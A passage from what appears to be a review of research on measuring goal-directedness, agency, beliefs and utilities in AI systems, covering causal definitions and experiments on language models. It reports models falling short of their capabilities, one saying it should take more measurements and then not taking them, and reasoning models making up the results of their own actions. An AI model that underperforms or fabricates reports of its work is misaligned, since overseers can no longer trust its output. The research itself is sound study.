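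Multiplying a utility function by a constant or adding a constant to it doesn't change the score. This improves on fixing β at 1, which would make a system seem more goal-directed whenever the modeller doubled all the utilities. The maximum score does depend on the size of the problem. A perfect heater scores 1 bit for one decision and 10 bits for ten, because ten correct choices are stronger evidence than one.

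MEG and the comparison with devices can give different results for a thermostat. An ordinary thermostat always does the right thing, so its MEG is as high as possible. But the calculation doesn't account for the one-line mechanical rule that predicts the thermostat equally well, so a high MEG shows only that the agent description is better than guessing, not that it is better than the mechanical one.

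### Looking for an unknown goal

If the modeller doesn't know what the system's goal might be, MEG becomes the highest score that any utility function in some class can achieve. The class can't be too wide, because any deterministic policy is the only optimal one for some utility function, as McGregor and colleagues' gambling machine illustrated. If the class included every utility function, every deterministic policy would get the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by considering only utility functions of *target variables*, which the modeller chooses to leave out the system's own actions. They add that, for the same reason, measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would not be very informative.

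They also prove that if a system can affect a target only through some intermediate variables, it is at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the target. For example, a heater that affects people's comfort only through the temperature is at least as goal-directed towards the temperature as towards their comfort. A modeller can therefore look for evidence of a long-term goal in short-term effects. But a high score for temperature doesn't show that temperature is the system's ultimate goal.

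The measure was tested in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares where the system must get from one corner to another without going over a cliff, while wind pushes it off course 30% of the time. One experiment made the goal easier by extending it from one square to two, three and four, and measured policies that were optimal for each version. The scores for the true goal were 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. Reaching a large goal is weaker evidence of trying, because more policies do it. But when a neural network was fitted to find the best utility function, the scores stayed between 32 and 36. The optimal policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted it better than the goal it was optimal for.

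In the other experiment, the policies acted at random some of the time. With 10% random actions, the score was 2.4 for the true goal and 26.1 for the fitted one. The low score is surprising for a policy that is nearly always optimal. It probably arose because the most random policies make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas this system was as likely to make a mistake at the edge of the cliff as anywhere else. Orseau and colleagues' agents make mistakes in the same way as this system, so their model would have suited it much better. How goal-directed an error-prone system looks therefore depends on what kind of mistakes the modeller expects.

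### Mice without cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. One of their technical objections involves a mouse in a maze with no cheese. Every route is equally good for finding cheese, so a mouse that wanders at random behaves just like one that is trying its best. They conclude that, on the definition they are criticizing, any agent is goal-directed towards anything outside its influence.

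MacDermott and colleagues had already answered this by proving that a system always scores 0 for a utility function it can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard respond that 0 is also the highest score available in that maze, so every way of behaving is equally goal-directed. They are right, but this doesn't undermine the measure, because the score reflects evidence of goal-directedness and an empty maze provides none.

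They then replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. The mouse's choices may affect its path but not the outcome. They say that whether the proof applies depends on how one models the situation, but the score follows directly from the definition. All policies achieve the same utility, and the most random of them chooses actions purely by chance, so the score is 0.

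Their conceptual objections are harder to answer. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it might want to eat the cheese now or claim it and eat it later. Someone can always add a further condition to a goal, and they doubt that a measure can distinguish the original goal from the more detailed one. MEG can distinguish them when they predict different actions, but otherwise it gives them the same score. In CliffWorld, it scored a narrower goal higher than the one the experimenters had set.

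MacDermott and colleagues accept much of this. They say that MEG depends heavily on the choice of variables, and that a system could score low because the modeller didn't think to measure what it was pursuing. They recommend treating the score as the evidence that a particular set of variables provides. Rajcic and Søgaard don't reject such measures as practical tools, provided that people state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether to call the result a property of the system. MacDermott and colleagues adopt Dennett's view that a goal is something one ascribes to a system because it helps with prediction.

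Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that the method fails when several agents respond to one another. They describe two mice that move at the same time while each observes the other's decision. A causal graph of this contains a loop, which the usual calculations can't handle. Game theory has methods for handling such loops, but the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The objection is serious for anyone who wants to explain both mice together. To score only one of them, a modeller could treat the other mouse's policy as a fixed part of the environment, but would not then know how either would respond if the other changed.

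Rajcic and Søgaard tested whether looking inside the system avoids these problems. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a second program, or probe, to identify each network's task from its weights. The probe did no better than chance. They take this as a sign that networks can implement the same goal in too many different ways for a probe to recognise it, though they acknowledge that the probe itself may be at fault. The result is also weak evidence about what researchers could learn from the activity inside larger networks, because the test used only the raw weights of tiny ones.

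Another possible test is to change the environment. In an example from MacDermott and colleagues, a mouse might learn to find cheese by looking for something yellow. As long as all the cheese is yellow and nothing else is, the goals "cheese" and "yellow things" predict its behaviour equally well. If the cheese were painted blue, the predictions would differ. MacDermott and colleagues similarly suggest that such experiments may distinguish true goals from ones that merely happen to fit.

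### Changing what actions do

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. They object that Orseau and colleagues' method considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe behaves optimally for stopping the water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. By contrast, a company that sets a price to maximise its profit would choose another price if it knew its customers had become more sensitive to price.

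To make the idea precise, they use a *mechanised causal graph*, which has two kinds of variables. *Object-level* variables describe what happens on one occasion. Each object-level variable has a *mechanism* variable, which determines how that object-level variable depends on the others.

One example is a heater controller that has to choose a setting without a temperature reading. It learns over many days from a signal that indicates whether the occupant is comfortable.

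| Object-level variable | Its mechanism |
|---|---|
| *D*: the setting, on or off | *D̃*: the controller's policy |
| *X*: the room, warm or cold | *X̃*: how the room responds to the setting |
| *U*: the occupant, comfortable or not | *Ũ*: which temperature the occupant likes |

The setting affects the room, which affects the occupant, so the object-level graph is *D* → *X* → *U*. At first, "on" warms the room, "off" leaves it cold, and the occupant likes warmth, so the controller learns to choose "on".

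The first algorithm finds the arrows by taking each pair of variables, holding all the others fixed, changing one of the pair and checking whether the other responds. Suppose an engineer rewires the unit so that "on" cools the room and "off" lets it warm up. The controller eventually learns to choose "off". The policy has responded to a change in how the room works, so the algorithm draws an arrow from *X̃* to *D̃*. If the engineer restores the wiring and someone who likes the cold moves in, the policy again changes to "off", and the algorithm draws an arrow from *Ũ* to *D̃*.

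It then has to tell what the controller is after from what is only a means to it. An arrow between mechanisms is *terminal* if it passes two tests, which are easiest to see on this example:

- The arrow from *Ũ* to *D̃* must survive when the engineer removes every further effect of *U*. It does, since the occupant's comfort has no further effects in the model.
- The same arrow must disappear when the engineer disconnects the setting from the room. It does, because no policy then makes any difference to the occupant, and the controller has no reason to change.

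The arrow from *X̃* to *D̃* fails the first test. If the occupant's comfort no longer depends on the temperature, the controller doesn't change its policy when the unit is rewired, because the temperature mattered only for its effect on the occupant.

A second algorithm uses this result to classify the variables. A variable is a *decision* if a terminal arrow points to its mechanism, and a *utility* if a terminal arrow starts from its mechanism. Here the room is neither, but the setting is a decision and the occupant's comfort is the utility, so the graph contains an agent.

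### The trained policy or the training process

An ordinary thermostat fails this test. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold. Its rule doesn't respond to the change, so the algorithm draws no arrow to *D̃*. But if the designers had known the heater would cool the room, they would probably have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that the thermostat is not an agent, but that the thermostat together with the process that created it is one.

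They say the same about reinforcement learning. The training process passes the test because training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, but the finished policy generally fails because nothing updates it any more. They consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

A fixed policy with memory is harder to classify. Suppose a controller's program never changes, but it tries "on", detects that the room got colder, and uses "off" from then on. If *D̃* is the whole program, the rewiring doesn't change it, and the controller fails. Kenton and colleagues suggest measuring a mechanism by observing many rounds after any learning has settled. On that reading, *D̃* is the setting the controller ends up with, which depends on the wiring, so the controller passes. Their remark that trained policies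 fail "in general" allows for exceptions, and whether a given policy is one depends on how much it can infer while running.

Failing the test is also poor evidence of safety. A frozen policy may bring about a harmful outcome very effectively in the environment it was trained for. Failing shows only that the policy would keep acting the same way if its actions stopped having that effect.

The definition is more useful for finding influence that a simpler diagram leaves out. Researchers had proposed a content recommender that maximises the clicks predicted by a model of its user, instead of the user's actual clicks. They argued that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that engineers usually build such a model from past data about users. If people reacted differently to recommendations, the data would be different, and so would the model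 and the recommender's policy. The recommender therefore adapts to how its recommendations influence people, which suggests that it influences them in a goal-directed way. The original diagram is the same whether or not the model is built from such data, so it doesn't show the problem.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their algorithms recover the correct graph, but only under strong assumptions. The system must already consist of decisions, utilities and chance events. Its agents must respond optimally to every change and keep their policies when a change gives them no reason to switch. The experimenter must be able to make each variable depend on its causes in any way. Without these assumptions, the algorithms may label something a decision that isn't one. The theorem therefore guarantees that the method finds ideal agents where they exist, but not that everything it finds is an agent.

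The algorithm also miscounts agents that share a goal. If separate heater and window controllers both learn to keep the same occupant comfortable, terminal arrows run from their shared utility to both policies, and the algorithm counts the controllers as a single agent. Kenton and colleagues hope to fix this.

MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Discovering Agents*, object that its method does not define which variables are mechanisms. One can draw the same causal model with or without labelling any variables as mechanisms, and the algorithm finds an agent only in the labelled version. Kenton and colleagues' account of repeated rounds partly answers this by treating a change to a mechanism as one that lasts long enough for the system to adapt to it, but someone still has to decide how long that is. MacDermott and colleagues' own measure, MEG, gives a degree of goal-directedness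 and runs on a laptop for small problems, but two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in the first move and so end up in different places. The causal test in *Discovering Agents* covers behaviour outside the usual circumstances, but it gives only a yes or no and requires experiments that may be impossible on a real system.

### One thermometer, three answers

Kenton and colleagues show how much the choice of variables matters with an example about a thermometer. A designer draws a blueprint, a factory builds a thermometer from it, and the thermometer gives correct or incorrect readings. If people began to measure temperature on another scale, the designer would draw another blueprint. Three modellers include different parts of this story:

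| Variables in the model | Blueprint | Thermometer | Correct reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| all three | decision | neither | utility |
| thermometer and reading | left out | decision | utility |
| blueprint and thermometer | decision | utility | left out |

The thermometer is a means in the first model, a decision in the second and a goal in the third. The models don't contradict one another. In the second, for example, calling the thermometer a decision means someone decided to produce that kind of thermometer to get correct readings. Kenton and colleagues call a choice of variables a frame, and say that what counts as a decision or a utility depends on the frame.

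### Four properties that depend on a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) extend this claim to agency as a whole in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They divide a definition by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde into four conditions: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behavior in pursuit of that goal. They argue that checking each condition requires first making a choice that the system itself doesn't settle, and they call the four choices together a *reference frame*.

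| Property | What the modeller must choose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| boundary | what is inside the system | the thermostat alone, or with the heater it controls |
| source of action | which causal variables to include | with or without the designer |
| goal | what counts as really pursuing one | whether a thermostat stuck at 20 degrees "wants" 20 degrees |
| adaptation | which changes in behaviour count | switching on in the cold, or only a change of rule |

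Abel and colleagues cite a result by Nan Jiang about learning programs that use a neural network. One can draw the agent's boundary around the whole network and its random-number generator, or around only the last few layers, and even the optimal policy may depend on this choice. For the source of action, they rely on Kenton and colleagues' point about causal variables.

Their argument about goals is familiar from inverse reinforcement learning. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, and a rock can count as having the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock. They argue that separating silly goals from serious ones takes something beyond behaviour. The argument about adaptation goes back to Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something. A thermostat's output changes with the temperature but its rule never does, so whether it adapts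 depends on whether one looks at the output or the rule.

Since agency requires all four properties, they conclude that it depends on a frame too. They describe the argument as purely philosophical and leave a mathematical definition of frames and a formal proof to later work.

The argument shows that nobody can reach a verdict without making these choices, but not that every verdict changes with them. For example, a system that fails at least one condition in every acceptable frame is not an agent in any of them, even if it fails a different condition each time. Abel and colleagues claim only that "nearly all" agents have several plausible boundaries, and that in some cases two choices of causal variables give different answers. Nobody can say how often the overall verdict changes until someone specifies which frames are acceptable.

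### Whether a relative verdict is arbitrary

Abel and colleagues call the choices behind a frame arbitrary, but once those choices are made, whether a thermostat is an agent is not a matter of taste. Speed also depends on a frame. A train passenger can be moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the ground and at rest relative to the train, and both figures are facts. Once the engineer has said what the variables are and how long the controller has to adapt, she can rewire the heater and find out whether the policy changes, and the result may well differ from what she expected.

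*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defends its relative definition of an agent in a similar way. Under that definition, whether something is an agent depends on what one counts as outside it, what one treats as an object and how far ahead one looks. The paper denies that this makes agency an arbitrary effect of the observer, because it compares systems only under the same choices. An ordinary thermostat and a learning controller can look equally agent-like if a modeller includes the designer of one but not the other's. When the same boundary is drawn around each, only the learning controller adapts to the rewired heater.

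The comparison with speed is imperfect because physicists have exact rules for converting speeds between frames, and nobody has a general rule of this kind for agency. The rules for speed guarantee that everyone is describing the same events. The three thermometer models fit together because Kenton and colleagues explain how the variables relate. Without a general rule, two people who disagree about whether a program is an agent may not be able to tell whether they disagree about the program or only about the frame.

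There is also no agreed way to choose a frame. Abel and colleagues suggest that one could select frames by how well they predict or explain behaviour, which is Dennett's criterion again. This would rule out some frames, such as one that puts the thermostat and the moon in one system, because they don't improve predictions. But it would still leave more than one, because measuring predictive success also involves choices. The heater's probability of being an agent fell from 0.77 to 0.27 when the modeller changed the list of devices, and the triangle that switched balloons was classified as an agent instead of a device once the modeller let agents change their minds.

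A verdict about whether something is an agent is much more convincing if it holds when one changes the system's boundary or what counts as adapting. A rock in a pipe doesn't adapt, whatever surroundings one includes, unless they include a person who chose the rock for its size. A frozen policy counts as an agent only if one includes its training or treats what it learns while running as a change of policy. Anyone who calls a frozen policy an agent, or denies that it is one, should therefore say where they drew the boundary and what they counted as adapting.

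## What tests on language models have found

A language model accepts any text and may reply with any text, chosen partly at random, so nobody can list everything it might do, as an engineer can for a thermostat. Researchers therefore give language models small sets of questions or tasks, infer a belief, a utility function or a goal from some of the answers, and check whether what they inferred predicts the other answers.

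### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether language models act as if they had degrees of belief. They described a situation with one unknown yes-or-no fact and asked about it in 16 ways. In one case, the language model reads about a 70-year-old man who reports no diabetes or high blood pressure, and the unknown fact is whether he has chronic kidney disease. Three prompts ask how likely this is: as a number between 0 and 1, as one of five ranges, and on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". Another asks whether to screen him. The other 12 specify when to say yes, in three wordings with four versions each:

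| Wording | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen him if the disease is at least this likely | 33.3% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Missing the disease costs this many times as much as screening a healthy patient | 2 | 4 | 9 | 19 |
| A bet loses 1 point if he is healthy and wins this many if he is ill | 2 | 4 | 9 | 19 |

The wordings in each column describe the same choice to someone who wants the best average result. A bet that wins 4 points or loses 1 is worth taking if 4*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* is above 20%. A language model that gives the man a 12% chance of having the disease should therefore say yes in the last two columns and no in the first two, whichever wording it gets.

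Smolin and Wilder used 500 cases from each of three domains. In the first, the cases were patients from a US health survey. The second was Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf. In the third, the language model had to predict which of two conditions in a social-science experiment would produce the higher average result. They tested nine models: three sizes of Gemma 3 (4B, 12B and 27B), Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra.

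They assume that each case has a hidden number *z* between 0 and 1, which they read as the degree of belief. Given *z*, the 16 answers are independent, so *z* must account for everything that links them. For each yes-or-no decision *j*, they assume

logit *P*(yes | *z*) = αⱼ + βⱼ·logit(*z*), with βⱼ > 0

where logit(*p*) = log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). The numerical probability that the language model reports varies around *z* itself, which ties *z* to the scale of probabilities.

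The condition βⱼ > 0 is a *monotonicity* restriction, which means that if *z* is higher for one patient than for another, the first must be more likely to get a "yes" under every wording. Without some such restriction, the language model could not fail the test, because one real number can encode any pattern of answers. There are 2¹³, or 8,192, ways to answer 13 yes-or-no questions, so a modeller could divide the range from 0 to 1 into 8,192 intervals and assign one pattern to each. Some value of *z* would then fit whatever the language model did, much as some teleo-environment fits any system.

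Smolin and Wilder fitted the formulas on some of the cases and tested them on about 100 new ones per domain. For each new case, they estimated *z* from the three probability questions and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also did the reverse, using the decisions to predict the probability answers. They scored the predictions by *concordance*, the fraction of pairs of cases put in the right order (0.5 for guessing), and by *R*², the share of the variation in the answers that the predictions account for.

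For the most capable language models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95 and *R*² between 60% and 90%. The strongest came close to saying yes exactly when *z* passed a threshold. Less capable models scored much lower, and their decisions still tended to follow *z*, but only weakly and noisily. Adding a second hidden number or allowing more flexible curves did not noticeably improve the predictions.

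A harder test used kinds of decision that the fitted formula had never seen. Smolin and Wilder replaced the separate parameters for each prompt with the threshold τ that the prompt implies:

logit *P*(yes | *z*) = α + β·(logit(*z*) − logit(τ))

They fitted this formula on two of the wordings and predicted the third, then did the same with domains, and then changed both at once. For the most capable language models, the predictions still put nearly all pairs in the right order, with *R*² between about 0.6 and 0.8. For weaker models, the predictions were much less accurate than when the formula had been fitted to similar decisions.

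The weaker models had trouble partly because they treated equivalent wordings differently, often needing a higher *z* to accept a bet than to say yes to the same choice in another wording. Smolin and Wilder note that this could be risk aversion. Choices alone could not show whether such a system doubts that the patient is ill or dislikes losing points, but the formula attributes the difference to the decision rule because the reported probability fixes the scale of *z*. For the best language models, the reported probability alone recovered over 90% of the predictive performance that all the other answers together provided.

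These results are strong evidence against the idea that a capable language model's answers are unconnected reactions to different wordings. But they do not rule out a simpler explanation, since a hospital calculator that turned each profile into a risk score and compared it with the stated threshold would pass almost perfectly. The prompts also ask for reasoning before an answer, so a capable language model may write down a probability and compare it with the threshold in its written reasoning. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that language models have beliefs. They claim that describing the models as having beliefs predicts their behaviour well in single decisions about one unknown fact.

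### Which entity has the belief

A language model's *weights*, the numbers fixed by training, are the same in every conversation. An *instance* is those weights together with the text of one conversation. Because a language model's output is partly random, two instances can start from the same question and reach different answers through different reasoning. A measured belief might therefore belong to the weights or to the instance.

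Smolin and Wilder branched conversations to test whether a passage of reasoning affects the probability a language model then gives. They took 30 cases in each domain and had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five passages of reasoning about each case, without asking for a number. They then asked for a probability five times after each passage, which gave 750 answers per language model and domain. Answers to the same case tended to be closer together when they followed the same passage, and the passage typically explained about half of the variation among them.

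In a second experiment, the researchers wrote 20 passages per case and asked all 16 questions after each. They used the probabilities reported after one passage to predict the decisions made after the same passage or a different one, and vice versa. Evidence from a different passage still gave useful predictions, so instances with the same weights tend to have similar beliefs. Evidence from the same passage generally gave better predictions, sometimes much better.

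Whether to treat the weights or the instance as the agent therefore depends on what the modeller wants to predict. The weights are enough to predict roughly how a language model will judge a patient, but predicting what it will do halfway through a conversation requires the instance. Abel and colleagues describe this kind of choice of boundary, but here an experimenter can measure how much the choice matters. Some philosophers suggest a third candidate, the persona that a language model adopts, but this experiment did not test it.

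The instance's belief may also be only what the passage implies. Someone who read the passage might predict the next answer equally well without knowing anything about the weights. Smolin and Wilder's comparison doesn't include such a reader, and adding one would be useful.

### One ranking of outcomes

Beliefs are only half of an agent description. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for the other half, a utility function. They showed 23 language models pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which one they would prefer. They then fitted a *random utility model*, in which the utility of each outcome *x* varies around a mean μ(*x*) with variance σ²(*x*). The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

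Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *x* has a mean of 1, *y* has a mean of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the language model should choose *x* 84% of the time.

Utility functions fit the choices of larger language models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Their utilities for lotteries also came closer to the expected utility of the prizes, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models chose the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Simple programs could also partly recover the utilities from the models' internal activity.

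Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense". In their most widely noticed example, GPT-4o's fitted utilities implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American ones. They calculated this rate from curves fitted to many choices, and note that the model may deny such a preference when asked directly.

The results rule out the idea that these choices are random or unrelated to one another. But some language models answer "A" to certain pairs whichever outcome comes first. The method averages over both orders, which turns this into a 50% preference and counts it as indifference. This is a generous reading, because the model may have no view on the matter and only a habit of choosing one letter. Mazeika and colleagues do give evidence that models always choose the same letter to express indifference, and the effect is rarer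 in larger models.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, challenge the assumption of a single ranking. They had seven open-weight language models compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes and people whom a runaway car might kill. If the choices came from one ranking with the same kind of noise on every item, they would obey *strong stochastic transitivity*. Under this rule, if A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, then A beats C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C. The choices broke the rule more than such noise could explain, even when the wording and order of the prompts stayed the same.

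This counts against a ranking with equal noise, but Mazeika and colleagues' formula gives each outcome its own variance, so its predictions can break the rule too. Suppose A, B and C have means of 2, 1 and 0, and variances of 15.875, 0.125 and 0.125. B then beats C 98% of the time, but A beats C only 69% of the time. The formula can't produce a true cycle, however, because the item with the higher mean always wins more than half the time. GPT-OSS-20B's choices formed such a cycle when it chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

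Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model draws on several consistent rankings. Suppose it follows one of three rankings at random, with equal probability, and these order the options as ABC, BCA and CAB. It will then choose A over B two thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. Mixtures of this kind often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. The effective number of rankings varied widely. On the car dilemmas, it was one for Gemma 4 31B and nearly five for DeepSeek-R1 14B.

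Chawla and colleagues suggest that the rankings are different systems of value, absorbed from the many people who wrote the training data. This can't be the whole explanation, because it also took nearly five rankings to fit OLMo 3 7B's comparisons of city populations, which have only one correct order. The extra rankings there may be different guesses, or the formula may be flexible enough to fit systematic errors. They claim only that language models behave as if they had several orderings, and explicitly make no claim about the mechanism. The mixture also picks a ranking separately for each comparison, so it doesn't show that any one instance keeps to a single ranking.

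### Preferences that don't motivate

A ranking inferred from forced choices might not guide anything else a language model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven newer language models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. They used Mazeika and colleagues' method to fit a utility ranking for each model, and the rankings predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. This result doesn't contradict Chawla and colleagues' findings, since a single ranking can predict most choices and still fail a strict test of how often each option wins. The two studies also used different language models and questions.

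Zhou and Ackerman then gave each language model a task, such as an essay or a translation, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won a competition. In one version the outcome came from the top third of the language model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Other language models judged the two pieces of work without knowing which outcome each was for.

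| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| told to make a strong effort against no such instruction | 76.8% |
| told it is "world-class" against told it is "skilled" | 61.2% |
| harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The others show that the language models could produce better or worse work and that the judges could tell the difference. The experiment therefore rules out one natural reading of the fitted utilities, that they are general goals a language model will make an effort to achieve. The utilities may still guide choices between explicit options. A language model might also have learned to do equally good work whatever is at stake, unless the potential harm is great enough to trigger its training against causing harm.

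Preferences may be more informative if researchers infer them from decisions closer to those they want to predict. According to *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), preferences inferred from choices with uncertain results describe later actions substantially better than stated preferences do. A single utility function may still not summarize preferences well. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked language models how much a given person would pay for various things, and found that no single utility function reproduced the answers faithfully. Those answers are guesses about somebody else, so they are only indirect evidence about a language model's own preferences.

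### Doing less than it could

The improvement that followed a simple instruction to make an effort suggests that language models don't always do their best by default. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, had already tried to measure this shortfall. They define goal-directedness as the extent to which a system uses its capabilities to achieve the goal it has been given:

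GD = (*R* − *R*₀) / (*R*_c − *R*₀)

*R* is the system's average result, *R*₀ is the average result of acting at random, and *R*_c is the result the system would achieve if it fully used its capabilities. A system that does as well as it can scores 1, even if its results are poor. Maximum-entropy goal-directedness, by contrast, doesn't adjust for mistakes that a system can't avoid.

In one task, the language model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of the blocks it was given. Each block was between 5 and 10 centimetres high. The model could measure a block any number of times, but each measurement had a random error of about 10%, so an accurate estimate took several measurements. With three blocks to choose from, a random pair makes a tower of 15 centimetres on average, and the best pair makes one of 16.25. Suppose a language model measures accurately enough to average 16.2 centimetres,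 but its towers average only 15.9. It has then gained 0.9 centimetres over random choice out of a possible 1.2, so its goal-directedness is 0.75.

To find *R*_c, Everitt and colleagues tested each language model on the parts of the task separately. They recorded its errors when it only had to estimate the height of a block, then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always picked the two blocks that seemed tallest. In other tasks, the model had to divide blocks into two towers of similar height, sometimes with random disturbances and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia.

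Most of the eight language models scored below 1 on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and the models ranked in roughly the same order on every task. All eight took fewer measurements when estimating heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking them. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still performed far below what it could have achieved.

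Inability to do the separate parts can't fully explain these scores, and further tests ruled out the length of the conversation. The logs also showed that the language models nearly always understood how the parts fitted together. But the measure assumes that a language model uses at least as much of its ability on the short tasks as on the long ones. If it uses less than its full ability on both, its score will be too high. A low score could also reflect either a weak goal or a competing one. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained these language models to finish quickly and give short answers, which conflicts with careful measuring.

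The language models in this study are all from early 2025 or before, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. Everitt and colleagues also tried models that reason at length before answering, but these often made up the results of their own actions.

### A maze and a useless key

A system can also miss its goal because it is wrong about its surroundings. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to distinguish such mistakes from a lack of goal-directedness by examining a language model's internals as well as its behaviour. They had GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, which it saw in full as text. They modelled the task as a POMDP with no hidden state, so they could compute the best moves from every square and compare them with the language model's moves.

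All of the language model's moves were optimal in open grids, and 66.6% were optimal in full mazes. Arghal and colleagues then reflected, rotated and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference, which counts against the rival description that the language model follows fixed habits, such as preferring to move right. However, the four moves always had the same effects, so the experiment isn't the test of agency that Kenton and colleagues proposed.

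Arghal and colleagues also added a key to some grids. When the key opened a door on the way to the goal, the language model succeeded every time. When they removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key. In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. A system that ignored the key might still take that path about half the time, so this result is weaker evidence of attraction to the key than it first appears.

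Arghal and colleagues suspect that the language model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. A modeller could describe this as a second, weaker goal of collecting keys or as a habit of moving towards them. Nothing in the experiment favours either description.

The behaviour was much worse when parts of the grid stayed hidden until the language model came near them. GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.1-Thinking, a frontier model at the time, both kept retracing their steps and heading for known dead ends. Arghal and colleagues left these grids out of their main study because they could not tell whether such behaviour showed a lack of ability or a lack of goal-directedness.

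To test what information GPT-OSS-20B held about the visible grids, the researchers trained probes to reconstruct each grid from the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing text. The better probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. It placed the goal and the language model's own position less than two squares from the truth on average, even in the largest grids, but reconstructed walls only roughly. Its overall accuracy fell from 75% before the language model reasoned about its move to 60% afterward. Probes for upcoming moves became more accurate at short range, predicting the next move correctly 42% of the time before reasoning and 66% afterward.

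If the reconstructed grid is what the language model believes, some of its mistakes may be sensible moves based on wrong beliefs. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were optimal in the reconstructed one. Overall, however, about 87% of moves were optimal in the real grid, compared with 82.5% in the reconstructed one, and one would expect the opposite if the language model acted on the reconstructed grid. Arghal and colleagues explain that the probe's reconstruction is imprecise and that they had forced it to give a single location for the goal. Allowing several possible locations raised the figure for the reconstructed grid above that for the real one, but it also makes it easier for any move to count as optimal.

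They also tested whether the language model uses this information, by replacing some of its activations with those from a grid with a different goal or starting position. This changed the model's moves only when they replaced the activations in every layer at once, and only in the text describing the grid or immediately before the move. Changing a single layer at the points where the probes had read the map had no effect.

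## Defining intention, deception and responsibility for AI systems

GPT-OSS-20B sometimes walked to a useless key, and the experiment couldn't show whether collecting keys was a goal or a habit. Courts and safety engineers face similar questions with higher stakes, such as whether a system meant to mislead someone. Researchers have tried to make such questions answerable by defining intention, deception and responsibility in terms of what a system would or could have done in other circumstances.

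### Intended outcomes and side effects

Someone who waters plants to make them grow would stop if the plants were certain to grow anyway. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, build a definition on this idea. The modeller supplies a causal model, the probabilities that the agent gives to the ways things could go, and a utility for each complete outcome. An agent intends to affect a set of variables *O* by doing *a* if *O* is part of some set *O*′ that meets two conditions:

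- if every variable in *O*′ were going to have the value that *a* gives it, whatever the agent did, some alternative action would be at least as good as *a*;
- no smaller part of *O*′ has this property.

The agent intends to bring about a particular value *o* if it intends to affect *O*, considers *o* possible after *a*, and expects no other possible value to be better.

Suppose the window is permanently shut and a noisy fan runs whenever the heater is on. A warm room is worth 1, running the heater subtracts 0.3 and the noise subtracts 0.2. The controller's model includes the fan, so the controller foresees the noise.

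| Action and circumstances | Utility |
|---|---|
| on | 0.5 |
| off | 0 |
| off, but the room is warm anyway | 1 |
| off, but the fan whirs anyway | −0.2 |
| off, but the room is warm and the fan whirs anyway | 0.8 |

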